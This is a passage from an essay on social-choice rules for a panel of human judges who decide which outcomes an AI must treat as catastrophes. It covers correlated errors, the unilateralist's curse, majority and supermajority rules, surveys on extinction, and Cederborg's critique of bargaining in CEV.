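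The radiologists also did worse than the theory predicts for independent readers. Five independent readers with the same average rates, deciding by simple majority, would catch 91% of cancers and recall only 21% of the patients without cancer. Real groups of five could not come close to both figures at once, probably because some mammograms mislead most readers, who then often make the same mistake.

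### When judges make the same mistakes

Judges who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes of error such as shared evidence, concepts, methods, and conditions like noise or heat. A secret ballot stops judges from copying one another but does not remove these causes. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call Condorcet's independence assumption "notoriously violated".

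*Aggregation of correlated votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* contains a proof that positive correlation between the votes of equally able jurors makes the jury less likely to be right. Adding jurors can make such a jury less accurate until it reaches a certain size, after which adding more makes it more accurate.

Suppose the eleven judges on the balanced panel all rely on the same source for one outcome in ten and give the same verdict, which is right 80% of the time. On the other nine, they err independently as before. Each judge is as accurate as in the original example, but with a threshold of 5 the panel now misses 2.2% of catastrophes instead of 0.2%. Lowering the threshold to a single veto would still leave it missing 2%, because no judge casts a veto when all of them make the same mistake.

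Unanimity also becomes less reassuring. After eleven clearing verdicts, the probability of a catastrophe is about 0.13%, because the judges may all have relied on the shared source. After seven clearing verdicts and four condemning ones, it is about 0.016%, because the split shows that they did not all rely on it. With M/F at 1,000, condemning has the lower expected loss whenever the probability exceeds about 0.1%. The panel should therefore be more worried by the unanimous clearance than by the split vote, at least until someone checks where the judges got their information.

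The case for giving reluctant judges a veto depends on eleven people having separate chances to notice the danger, so shared errors weaken it. If each judge independently misses 70% of catastrophes, only 2% get past all eleven. But if they all miss the same 70% because the descriptions leave out the crucial fact, no rule for counting verdicts will help.

Adding judges does not remove this problem. Their errors are independent only after we hold fixed everything the judges have in common, including any misleading evidence, and judges facing misleading evidence are likely to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It offers a weaker theorem that assumes only that judges face helpful circumstances more often than misleading ones. Under this theorem, larger panels are still more reliable, but their accuracy levels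 off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence points the right way. If the descriptions of 3% of outcomes mislead most judges, a panel of a million will still misjudge about 3% of outcomes.

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, is more optimistic. He proves that as a society grows, a suitable voting rule still approaches the right answer if the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes move together, becomes small. This could happen if people mostly share errors with their neighbours or colleagues, but not if everyone reads the same description of an outcome. It also wouldn't happen if a single AI model predicts each judge's verdict, since a flaw in that model could affect every prediction. A hundred predictions from one model may therefore be much weaker evidence than verdicts from a hundred people.

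Discussion gives judges more sources in common, which makes their verdicts more alike, but it usually also makes each judge better informed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the benefit should outweigh the harm in most cases, but groups can also spread misleading evidence or follow a bad opinion leader. Wolf and colleagues prefer to combine independent assessments without discussion, partly to avoid groupthink. For a panel on catastrophes, a sensible compromise is to record independent verdicts first and then let anyone who condemns an outcome explain why. A judge who has spotted an obscure flaw can then show it to the others, which raises their hit rate and reduces the need for a veto.

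### The unilateralist's curse and its mirror image

The single veto has a further problem even when judges are independent, well-meaning and unbiased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) first describes the opposite case, in which any one member of a group can act for everyone. In one example, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most think the discovery too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference. The more people who can make such a decision alone, the more likely it is that at least one will badly overestimate its benefits.

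In their model, an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If G(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the probability that at least one person takes a harmful action is

1 − G(−V)^N.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1. One person alone would act wrongly 16% of the time. The probability that at least one person does so is about 50% in a group of four and 85% in a group of eleven. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the obverse of Condorcet's theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to approach the truth, while its highest estimate moves further above the truth. A panel that must be unanimous to condemn an outcome has the same problem, because the AI may pursue any outcome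 that even one judge clears.

The reverse problem arises when any one person can stop an action. Bostrom and colleagues call the two problems formally equivalent, with "merely the sign reversed". Their examples include the veto in the UN Security Council and the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed in the underworld.

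Under the single-veto rule, the most alarmed judge decides. If an outcome's true value is +2 in the same model, each judge has only a 2.3% chance of thinking it harmful, but a panel of 11 would condemn it 22% of the time and a panel of 100 would do so 90% of the time. In the running example, 2 of the 100 judges condemn the AI's doing nothing, which is about as many as random error alone would produce for an outcome with a true value of +2.

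A judge can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Someone able to act alone should ask how good the action would be if everyone else had judged it less favourably, because their decision makes a difference only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when an action's possible values are normally distributed around zero with the same spread as the errors in people's estimates, two people should each act only if their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. A judge with a veto would make the same correction in reverse and condemn only an outcome that looked clearly bad. Judges would then sometimes vote against their own evidence, so their verdicts would no longer simply report what they think.

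Bostrom and colleagues also suggest a majority vote, which follows the middle estimate and so ignores the extremes. In their simulation with five people, it does almost as well as knowing the true value. The simulation favours a majority because people in it overestimate the value of an action as often as they underestimate it. Judges who miss most catastrophes but almost never raise a false alarm err mostly in one direction, so a veto can be the best rule for a small panel of them.

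The main objection to this argument comes from history. Bostrom and colleagues concede that people now credit much important progress to dissidents who defied most of their contemporaries. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed the leak. They reply that successful defiance may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses their concession to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. If the essay is right, the case for requiring unanimity to condemn becomes somewhat stronger, because one supporter can then keep an option open. The case for the single veto becomes weaker, because any one opponent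 could have used it to stop the dissidents.

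## What each rule does when people disagree about values

Calculating which threshold's errors do the least harm requires a right answer, and disputes about values may not have one. The judges who lose such a dispute have not necessarily made a mistake, so the rule has to be fair to them. The arguments for majority rule, supermajorities and individual vetoes rest on different ideas of fairness, and the three rules differ in how they treat the 62 judges who condemn AI successors and the 38 who clear them.

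### How far people disagree

In the running example, 96 of 100 judges condemn human extinction, but real surveys show more disagreement. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad or not bad, and 78% called it bad. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked about extinction within the next 100 years and also offered a neutral answer.

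| Sample | Bad | Neither good nor bad | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 185 people | 68.6% | 24.9% | 6.5% |
| China, 143 people | 69.9% | 21.0% | 9.1% |
| United States, 251 people | 66.1% | 27.1% | 6.8% |

If "bad" counts as a condemning verdict, a rule that requires two thirds of people to condemn an outcome would class extinction as a catastrophe for the first two samples but permit it for the third. These are small online samples, and calling an outcome bad is not the same as calling it a catastrophe. Some people who chose the neutral answer might also condemn extinction if they had to say yes or no. Still, a designer can't assume that a rule with a high threshold would class even extinction as a catastrophe.

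Verdicts also depend on what the description mentions. Schubert and colleagues asked people in Britain to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no deaths to 80%. The share rose to 50% when people were reminded of the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they were told that survivors would eventually enjoy a utopia. It was 47% in a version where the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, although that version made no statistically significant difference in an American sample. Some apparent conflicts of value may therefore arise because judges are thinking about different consequences.

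Surveys rarely ask directly whether replacement by AI would be a catastrophe. Some people want it, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), which describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor". An October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, reported by Android Central, asked how likely various AI futures were, so it gives little evidence of how bad people would find them. In Rasmussen Reports' *(POLL) 41% of young voters say they'd give AI government power* (2025), 41% of likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported handing most public policy decisions to an advanced AI, and 49% opposed it. The Christian Post reports that 36% of the 1,496 respondents would let an AI control individual rights, including rights of speech and religion. The Heartland Institute, an advocacy think tank, was a partner in the poll, so other pollsters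 need to confirm its results.

The evidence on how people judge the safety of AI systems' output is much better. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 Americans rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". The majority verdict differed from a safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert judged 30% of all conversations unsafe when the majority judged them safe, and 4% safe when the majority judged them unsafe.

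*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) later applied the method to AI-generated images, with 637 raters from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity. Agreement among them was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen divisive images. The raters' backgrounds explained only some of the disagreement. The probability that a woman gave a higher harm score than a man was 0.55, and the probability that a Black rater gave a higher score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

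Experts disagree about values too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 researchers usually want as a minimum, and was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. Interviews revealed different priorities, including safety, keeping the patient engaged, and the patient's culture. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists were applying incompatible clinical philosophies rather than making errors. The study shows that such conflicts occur among experts, but three psychiatrists are too few to show how common they are.

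Before choosing a rule, a designer should find out why the panel disagrees. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misunderstandings of the task, ambiguous instructions and real differences in values. Better training can fix misunderstandings, and clearer wording can fix ambiguity. The researchers acknowledge that the line between ambiguity and values is blurry, because clarifying a word like "harm" often means taking a side. In the case of the AI successors, the designer could state whether the successors have experiences and ask the judges again. The rest of this section assumes that the judges still split 62 to 38.

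### Majority rule and an equal chance of getting one's way

The political scientist Douglas Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considered which rule a person should choose before knowing what the group will vote on. Rae's chooser wants the group's decision to match their own verdict as often as possible. Michael Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a Theorem on Majority Rule* that simple majority is the best choice under these assumptions:

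- every judge has the same probability of condemning an outcome, independently of the others;
- being overruled is equally bad for every judge, and equally bad for those who condemned the outcome and those who cleared it.

If c out of n judges condemn an outcome, forbidding it overrules n − c people and permitting it overrules c. Majority rule always overrules the smaller group, so it gives a randomly chosen judge the lowest possible chance of being overruled. On a panel of five who each condemn half of all outcomes at random, majority rule matches a given judge's verdict 69% of the time, compared with 53% for the single veto. In the AI successors case, majority rule overrules 38 people, while requiring two-thirds to condemn overrules 62.

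The assumption of equal costs is doubtful when the question is whether something is a catastrophe. Suppose that being overruled is w times as bad for a judge who condemned an outcome as for one who cleared it. The smallest total loss then comes from condemning the outcome when w × c > n − c, which means when

c > n / (1 + w).

Suppose living through what one considers a catastrophe is w times as bad as losing an outcome one would have accepted. With 100 judges and w = 2, the best threshold is 34 catastrophe verdicts, which means two thirds of the judges must clear an outcome. If w = 1/2, the best threshold is 67. A single veto is best only if w is greater than 99, so this version of the argument supports a low threshold far more readily than a veto.

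A deeper problem is that real people often know which side they will be on. In the running example, 30 judges condemn the end of organised religion. If they are believers, they will probably also condemn many related outcomes, and the majority could overrule them every time. Telling them that they had an equal chance of being born into the majority is unlikely to persuade them that this is fair. Oesterling and colleagues warn that majority voting can silence minority perspectives in this way. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting typically produces a Western, White, male standard.

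The image study gives this charge some support. In simulations that compared five raters from one ethnic group with five from outside it, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 images as biased that the others considered safe. White raters missed 17 images that the others flagged. But the set contained 450 images chosen to test for bias, so each group's distinctive objections applied to at most about 6% of them. On that evidence, majority rule overrides some groups, but only on particular subjects.

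### Supermajorities and the cost of reaching agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock defended more demanding rules in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They also imagined a person choosing a rule before knowing which decisions would come up, but they had this person weigh two costs. External costs are the losses the person expects from decisions others make against that person's wishes. These costs fall as the number of people who must agree rises, and reach zero under unanimity, because everyone can then block a harmful decision. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number who must agree, and rise steeply close to unanimity, because each remaining holdout can demand large concessions in return for consent.

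If m is the number of people who must agree, E(m) the external cost and D(m) the decision-making cost, the best rule minimises

E(m) + D(m).

A threshold of one half has no special status in this sum. Buchanan and Tullock expected people to choose different rules for different kinds of decision, with rules closer to unanimity for decisions that could greatly harm a person.

For a panel on catastrophes, m is the number of judges who must clear an outcome before the AI may pursue it. A powerful AI could impose enormous losses on people who object, which raises E. It could also search thousands of possible plans for one that nearly everyone clears, which lowers D. Both effects favour a large m, and thus a low threshold for condemning. The AI successors are an easy case. Only 38 judges clear them, and the person in Buchanan and Tullock's argument would surely demand more than that for an irreversible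 change that affects everybody.

Their argument relies on bargaining, though. People who expect to lose from a proposal can ask for changes or compensation until they agree, whereas a judge who can only answer yes or no cannot say what would change the verdict. A designer could restore some of the bargaining by asking the 62 for their reasons and letting the AI revise the plan. Many of them might accept AI successors who live alongside humans, with everyone still free to have children. The panel would then be judging a plan for coexistence, and replacing humans would still be forbidden.

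Critics object that the argument ignores people who lose when nothing changes. Brian Barry, in *Political Argument* (1965), imagined five strangers in a railway compartment with no sign saying whether smoking is allowed. Requiring unanimous consent favours the non-smokers if the rule applies to smoking, and the smokers if it applies to a ban. Some of the 38 may likewise believe that forbidding AI successors would prevent a vast amount of happiness, which is a serious loss if they are right. Their case for a higher threshold is weaker than the smokers', because a later panel could lift the prohibition but could not reverse the replacement of humanity.

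### Rights and the individual veto

Majority rule and Buchanan and Tullock's calculation both allow many small benefits to outweigh a grave loss to one person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1998) rejects this in *What We Owe to Each Other*. He holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person's objection is considered separately, so small objections from different people do not add up. In his example, a technician trapped under equipment in a television station is receiving painful electric shocks. The station could free him at once by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks it must do so however many people are watching.

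On this view, one person's objection, if strong enough, could make the replacement of humanity wrong regardless of the 62 to 38 split. But Scanlon's test does not give everyone a veto, because it is unreasonable to reject a principle for burdening you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. A panel that used his test would need to know the reasons for each verdict, and someone would have to compare them.

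Scanlon's test would also exclude reasons that many judges find compelling. It lets people reject a principle only for personal reasons, such as what living under it would do to them. A judge could object to having to remain childless so that AI could replace humanity, but not on the grounds that human civilisation is valuable in itself. Yet when Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the loss of all human progress was among the reasons that people endorsed most strongly. If everyone chose childlessness freely, the test might give little ground for objecting to the replacement of humanity, and many of the 62 would regard that as a defect.

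A narrower proposal gives each person a veto only over matters that are private to them. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even this can conflict with what everybody wants. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Sen's theorem to AI systems that learn from human feedback. It states that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- it works for every possible combination of preferences;
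- it never chooses an outcome if everyone prefers another available one;
- it gives at least two people the final say between a pair of outcomes that differ only in something private to that person.

Sen's example has a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man read it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. Each has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. The prude's right rules out his reading it, since he prefers that nobody does, and the lewd man's right rules out leaving it unread. The only outcome left is that the lewd man reads it, but both would prefer the prude to read it, so that outcome is ruled out too.

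Mishra concludes that no democratic form of such training can respect every user's private ethical preferences. This is too strong as a prediction, because the theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict, typically when people care about one another's private choices. It doesn't show how often those combinations occur. The rankings in Mishra's example, about statements on a political party, don't produce the conflict, but the theorem doesn't depend on that example.

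A standard for catastrophes can also avoid the paradox, because it does not need the second condition. Judges can all prefer one outcome to another and still agree that neither is a catastrophe. The AI could therefore let the lewd man read the book, which respects both men's rights, even though both would prefer something else. An AI that has to choose the best outcome cannot avoid the paradox this way. Private rights do not help with the question of AI successors, however, because the future of humanity is not a private matter for anyone on the panel.

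### Strength of feeling

Yes-or-no verdicts leave out how strongly judges feel. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky suggests that a strong and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%. If strengths add up, the 10% prevail when their preference is on average more than six times as strong. In the AI successors case, the 38 would prevail if they cared more than 1.63 times as much as the 62.

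Counting strength of feeling would fix an unfairness in majority rule, but it requires a way to compare one person's feelings with another's. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study had the same instructions and five-point scales, yet some gave consistently higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points. A panel could not easily tell whether a judge with extreme ratings cared more or just used the scale differently. Judges who knew that stronger ratings counted for more would also have a reason to exaggerate.

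Ratings may also be a poor guide to what people would give up. Coleman and colleagues' American respondents rated the badness of extinction at 5.56 out of 7 on average. But when they ranked eight social issues by importance, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The two answers are compatible, since respondents may have thought extinction unlikely, but concern can appear stronger or weaker depending on how it is measured. A designer could more safely use ratings to decide which split verdicts need further study than to settle them.

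### Agreement within opposed groups

Another way to protect minorities is to require support from people who usually disagree. Polis, an online consultation tool, asks participants to vote on short statements and sorts them into groups by how they voted. For each statement, it calculates (agreeing votes + 1) / (all votes + 2) within each group and multiplies the results, so a statement scores well only if every group tends to support it.

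Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add corrections to posts, does something similar without fixed groups. Volunteers write notes and rate whether other people's notes are helpful. The system predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating and i_u is how generously the user rates in general. f_u is the user's viewpoint and f_n is the note's slant, so their product is large when a note suits the user's side. i_n is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint. The system estimates these numbers from past ratings, with a penalty that favors explaining ratings by viewpoint where possible. In the basic version, X shows a note as helpful if i_n is at least 0.40. A note that only one side likes gets a large f_n and a low i_n, even if that side has more users.

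Stefan Wojcik and colleagues tested the method in *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper that uses the system's original name. In a survey experiment with randomly assigned notes, the notes that the method selected did better than those with the highest average ratings. On the platform, people who saw a selected note were less likely to share the post. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas reported in 2025 that more than 90% of submitted notes never reached the public. That matters little when the default is a post without a note, but a panel on catastrophes would need a rule for every outcome on which the groups failed to agree.

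Suppose the panel contains two opposed groups of 50, and a rule counts an outcome as a catastrophe only if a majority of each group condemns it. The verdict on the AI successors then depends on which 62 panelists condemn them. If 31 come from each group, the successors are a catastrophe. If 48 come from one group and 14 from the other, the successors are permitted. Polis's formula scores the condemnation 0.38 in the even case and 0.27 in the uneven one. If the rule instead permits an outcome only when a majority of each group clears it, the successors are a catastrophe in both cases.

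Requiring both groups to clear gives each group a veto, which reasonably protects a minority that would otherwise always lose. It also gives great power to whoever draws the groups, since a group of ten could block what ninety others accept. Judging by the image study by Rastogi and colleagues, grouping people by demographics would miss most of the conflict. Members of broad groups, such as women or Black raters, agreed with each other at most 12% more than with outsiders, although for young Black raters the difference was nearly 40%. Grouping people by their past verdicts, as Polis does, tracks disagreement more directly, but it needs verdicts on many more than six outcomes.

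### What people think a divided group should do

Few experiments have asked people which rule they would want a divided group to use. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017) showed 400 Americans six stories about a committee of ten. The committee had split 6 to 4 or 9 to 1 over the arguments for a conclusion, such as banning a football player for three games or stocking up on flu medicine. Participants chose whether the committee should accept the conclusion that the majority's votes supported, or declare itself undecided and pass the question to another body.

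Overall, 64% of the answers followed the majority. That share was 68% when the decision harmed nobody in particular and 59% when it imposed a burden or punishment on a person. It was also lower after a 6–4 split (58%) than after a 9–1 split. When a decision both harmed someone and had only narrow support, participants showed little preference for either option. In some versions, the researchers told participants that every committee member would have to defend the decision or share the blame for a mistake, but this made no significant difference.

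The split over AI successors is close to 6–4, and replacing humanity would affect people far more than a football ban. The experiment therefore suggests that many people would be uneasy about letting a narrow majority approve such a change. It offers less support for letting a minority decide, because participants could choose only between the majority's conclusion and further investigation. On a question this large, the AI would have to leave humanity in place while it investigated further.

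## Extremist and idiosyncratic judges

The panel splits into two large camps over the AI successors, but some verdicts come from only one or two judges. An idiosyncratic judge condemns or clears what almost nobody else does, like someone who regards any use of powerful AI as a catastrophe. A hostile judge wants other people to be harmed and gives verdicts accordingly. Both report what they think. Judges who misreport their views, for instance to sell a veto, are a separate problem.

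### How many judges can force or block a condemnation

With a threshold of k out of n judges, any k judges can force a condemnation, whatever the others say. Any n − k + 1 judges can block one by clearing the outcome, because at most k − 1 judges are left to condemn it.

| Threshold on a panel of 100 | Judges who can force a condemnation | Judges who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (single veto) | 1 | 100 |
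| k = 34 (two thirds needed to clear) | 34 | 67 |
| k = 51 (simple majority) | 51 | 50 |
| k = 67 (two thirds needed to condemn) | 67 | 34 |
| k = 100 (unanimity to condemn) | 100 | 1 |

The number of judges needed to forbid an outcome and the number needed to get it permitted always add up to 101, so raising the threshold makes it harder for a small group to forbid harmless outcomes but easier for one to get terrible outcomes permitted. A simple majority balances these two dangers almost exactly, which is a good reason to choose it if both kinds of abuse are equally likely and equally harmful. A designer who worries more about judges permitting cruelty than about judges forbidding harmless things should accept a lower threshold.

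The table shows the worst case for an extremist group, where every other judge votes against it. Extremists usually have some sincere judges on their side. If c(x) judges sincerely condemn an outcome, a group that wants to forbid it needs only k − c(x) more condemning verdicts. A group that wants to permit it needs c(x) − k + 1 of the condemning judges to change sides.

In the running example, 30 judges condemn the end of organised religion. Four more could forbid it under k = 34, while a majority rule would require 21 more and k = 67 would require 37. The verdict on human extinction is much harder to change. Of the 96 judges who condemn it, 63 would have to change sides for it to be permitted under k = 34, and 30 under k = 67. Small factions matter most when the number of honest judges who condemn an outcome is already close to the threshold. For example, five more judges could forbid the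 AI successors under k = 67.

### One odd verdict on a large panel

Under the single-veto rule, idiosyncratic judges do more damage as the panel grows. Suppose each judge independently condemns a harmless outcome with probability r. The outcome survives a panel of n judges with probability

(1 − r)^n.

If each judge independently has a 1% chance of wrongly condemning a harmless outcome, that outcome survives 100 judges 37% of the time and 1,000 judges only 0.004% of the time. A panel of 69 condemns half of all harmless outcomes. For a panel of 1,000 to clear nine harmless outcomes in ten, each judge could wrongly condemn no more than about one in 9,500, which would be hard for people judging unfamiliar futures. Designers usually want a large panel because it represents more of the public, but when a single veto is enough to condemn an outcome, adding judges makes wrongful condemnation more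 likely.

Requiring unanimity to condemn an outcome has the opposite problem, because a single judge can block the condemnation. In one of the American samples that Coleman and colleagues surveyed, 6.5% of people called human extinction good. If those people would also clear it, a panel of 100 people drawn at random from that population would have only about a 0.1% chance of unanimously condemning extinction.

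These calculations assume that each verdict is independent, but people with unusual convictions tend to apply them consistently. Suppose 1% of the population thinks that any use of powerful AI is a catastrophe. A random panel of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and if it does, it will condemn every outcome in which the AI acts. If it doesn't, the conviction has no effect. The average number of harmless outcomes lost is the same as before, but the actual number now depends heavily on who is on the panel.

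### Cederborg's argument about hostile bargainers

A few hostile people can do far more harm when a system lets people bargain. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg shows this for a parliamentary version of Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In that version, each person has a delegate who represents their informed wishes, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI should do. Cederborg assumes the delegates represent people perfectly, so any remaining problem must come from the rules. His argument has five steps.

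1. The delegates must negotiate as if a random draw would settle the vote, so that 1% of the votes would carry a 1% chance of dictating the outcome. No draw actually takes place. The assumption forces majorities to compromise, since otherwise a narrow majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.
2. A tiny group of fanatics sincerely believes that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. Their delegates will vote for that punishment unless the others offer them something they value more.
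3. The heretics' delegates must treat those votes as a small but real chance of the worst punishment. They would rather accept a lesser punishment with near certainty.
4. The fanatics also prefer a near-certain lesser punishment to a tiny chance of the worst one, so almost everyone votes for the lesser punishment.
5. The lesser punishment may still be horrific. It only has to be much better than the worst thing a very capable AI could devise.

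The fanatics don't have to bluff, because they really want what they threaten to do. A commenter who later reviewed the post suggested a smaller version with five people, one of them a sadist who would spank the others. Suppose the other four would each choose cake for everyone, and a spanking is five times as bad as cake is good. If a random person were to decide, each of the four would expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, which is worse than getting nothing, so they would give up all the cake to remove the risk.

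More generally, let p be the hostile share of the population, B the value of a good future to everyone else, and H the harm that the hostile people want to inflict. Everyone else expects

(1 − p)B − pH

if negotiations fail, and should accept any deal worth more than that. The hostile group's bargaining power therefore grows with the harm it wants to do.

Yudkowsky accepted the argument in a note he added in 2023 to the Arbital page on his proposal, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. In his example, 1% of people would prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. For the other 99%, the formula gives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so they would settle for a future worth nothing to them, and the 1% "can steal the entire future". If Hell were 1,000 times as bad, the 99% would accept a future about nine times as bad as Heaven is good.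 Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to bargain from a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

The size of the effect depends on how bad the worst futures are compared with how good the best ones are. Future minds might be capable of happiness as intense as the worst suffering. If H equals B, the 99% expect 0.98 of the value of a good future, and the 1% can demand only about 2% of it. Fanatics might also give up their views if they knew more and reflected longer. That would reduce the problem for CEV, which relies on people's reflective wishes, but not for a panel that counts the verdicts people give today.

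### What carries over to yes-or-no verdicts

Most of Cederborg's argument doesn't apply to a panel with a fixed threshold. Judges can forbid an outcome or leave it open, but they can't make the AI pursue it. A judge who wants to see everyone tortured has only one verdict, like every other judge, and the judges don't bargain over an imaginary lottery.

Systems that measure how much people want things can lose this protection. Cederborg's follow-up post, *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), considers an AI that rescales everyone's ratings to have the same variance and then adds them up. Bob gives one outcome the highest rating and every other outcome the lowest. If an ordinary judge rates half of all outcomes good and half bad, the rescaled gap between good and bad is 2. With m outcomes, the gap between Bob's favourite and the rest is about √m. Once the AI considered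 more than about 39,000 outcomes, Bob would outvote 99 ordinary judges who all rated his favourite bad, which could not happen if each verdict counted once.

The extreme thresholds bring back part of the danger. Under unanimity to condemn, one hostile judge can get the torture of everyone else permitted by clearing it. The AI would not have to pursue that outcome, but the standard would not stop it from obeying someone who ordered it. Under the single veto, any victim on the panel can condemn cruelty, so a hostile judge cannot get it permitted. But the hostile judge can still condemn everything the others want and demand concessions for clearing some of it. How much the others would concede depends on what the AI does when the panel has condemned every option.

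Majority rule has a different weakness, which is that it can leave a large minority unprotected. In the same follow-up, Cederborg imagines a group of 51% who agree about everything and would rather like the AI to hurt the other 49%. On a panel of 100 with k = 51, the 49 victims are two verdicts short of forbidding it. With k = 34 they could forbid it, although a minority of 33 could not. Cederborg points out that a narrow majority in ordinary politics would drop such a plan if it risked civil war, whereas a powerful AI could carry it out without the majority sacrificing or risking anything.

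### Excluding fanatics

The most direct remedy is to leave hostile people out. Arbital describes a fallback for CEV in case a check by the project's contributors rejects the first result. The AI would then repeat the process without the parts of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. The justification is that someone who thinks it acceptable to override others can't fairly complain about being overridden.

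It is difficult to decide who counts as a fanatic. Cederborg describes the belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell as a common moral position. A test that excluded everyone who held this belief could remove many people who would never hurt anybody. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of humanity would happily live in a world where people could create artificial minds and hurt them. Excluding those people would leave a small minority in charge of the standard. Any exclusion also gives other groups reason to fear they will be next, which makes it harder to agree on a panel.

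The extreme thresholds would also require almost perfect screening. Suppose 1% of people are hostile and a test catches 90% of them, so that about one in a thousand of the remaining candidates is hostile. A random panel of 1,000 would still have a 63% chance of including at least one hostile judge, who could block any condemnation if it had to be unanimous. Under a threshold of a third or a half, a few hostile judges rarely change the result, so excluding them helps much less.

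### Giving each person a say over preferences about them

Cederborg's own remedy limits which preferences count. In his modified version of parliamentary CEV, the AI counts a preference about a person, Steve, only if it amounts to concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of counting it. Everyone else gets the same protection. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve no longer counts, so they can't use it as a threat.

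On a panel, the equivalent would be to ignore a fanatic's verdict clearing the torture of Steve. In the simplest cases, this would fix the rule that condemnation must be unanimous. If 99 judges condemn the torture and the only judge who clears it does so because they want Steve to suffer, ignoring that verdict makes the condemnation unanimous.

Cederborg concedes that his remedy gives up the idea of an AI that does what a group wants. His 2025 post gives the example of Dave, who likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him, and they all feel equally strongly. An AI that follows the group would change Dave, but one that gives him a say over preferences about himself would leave him alone. This loss matters little for a standard of catastrophe, which only has to forbid changing Dave against his will.

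Outcomes that affect everyone, such as extinction, world dictatorship and replacement by AI successors, are a bigger problem. If everyone has the final say over what happens to them, every judge can veto these outcomes, and the survival arithmetic for the single veto applies again. Cederborg identifies a similar flaw in a proposal to let delegates vote only for actions that make nobody worse off. He argues that with billions of people, everything the AI could do, including doing nothing, makes somebody worse off, so the delegates would have no actions to vote for.

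Somebody must also decide what counts as concern for Steve's well-being. A fanatic may want Steve to suffer because he sincerely believes that suffering will save Steve's soul. Cederborg thinks any common-sense reading of his rule would exclude this preference, and he is probably right about eternal torture. Milder preferences are less clear, such as a judge's wish to force Steve to give up drugs or gambling for his own good.

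### Requiring several vetoes

A designer could require a few judges to agree before condemning an outcome, which would keep most of the caution of a single veto. If each judge condemns a harmless outcome 1% of the time, requiring a few to agree removes most false alarms.

| Condemning verdicts needed | Harmless outcomes that survive 100 judges | Harmless outcomes that survive 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|
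| 1 | 37% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 92% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 3% |

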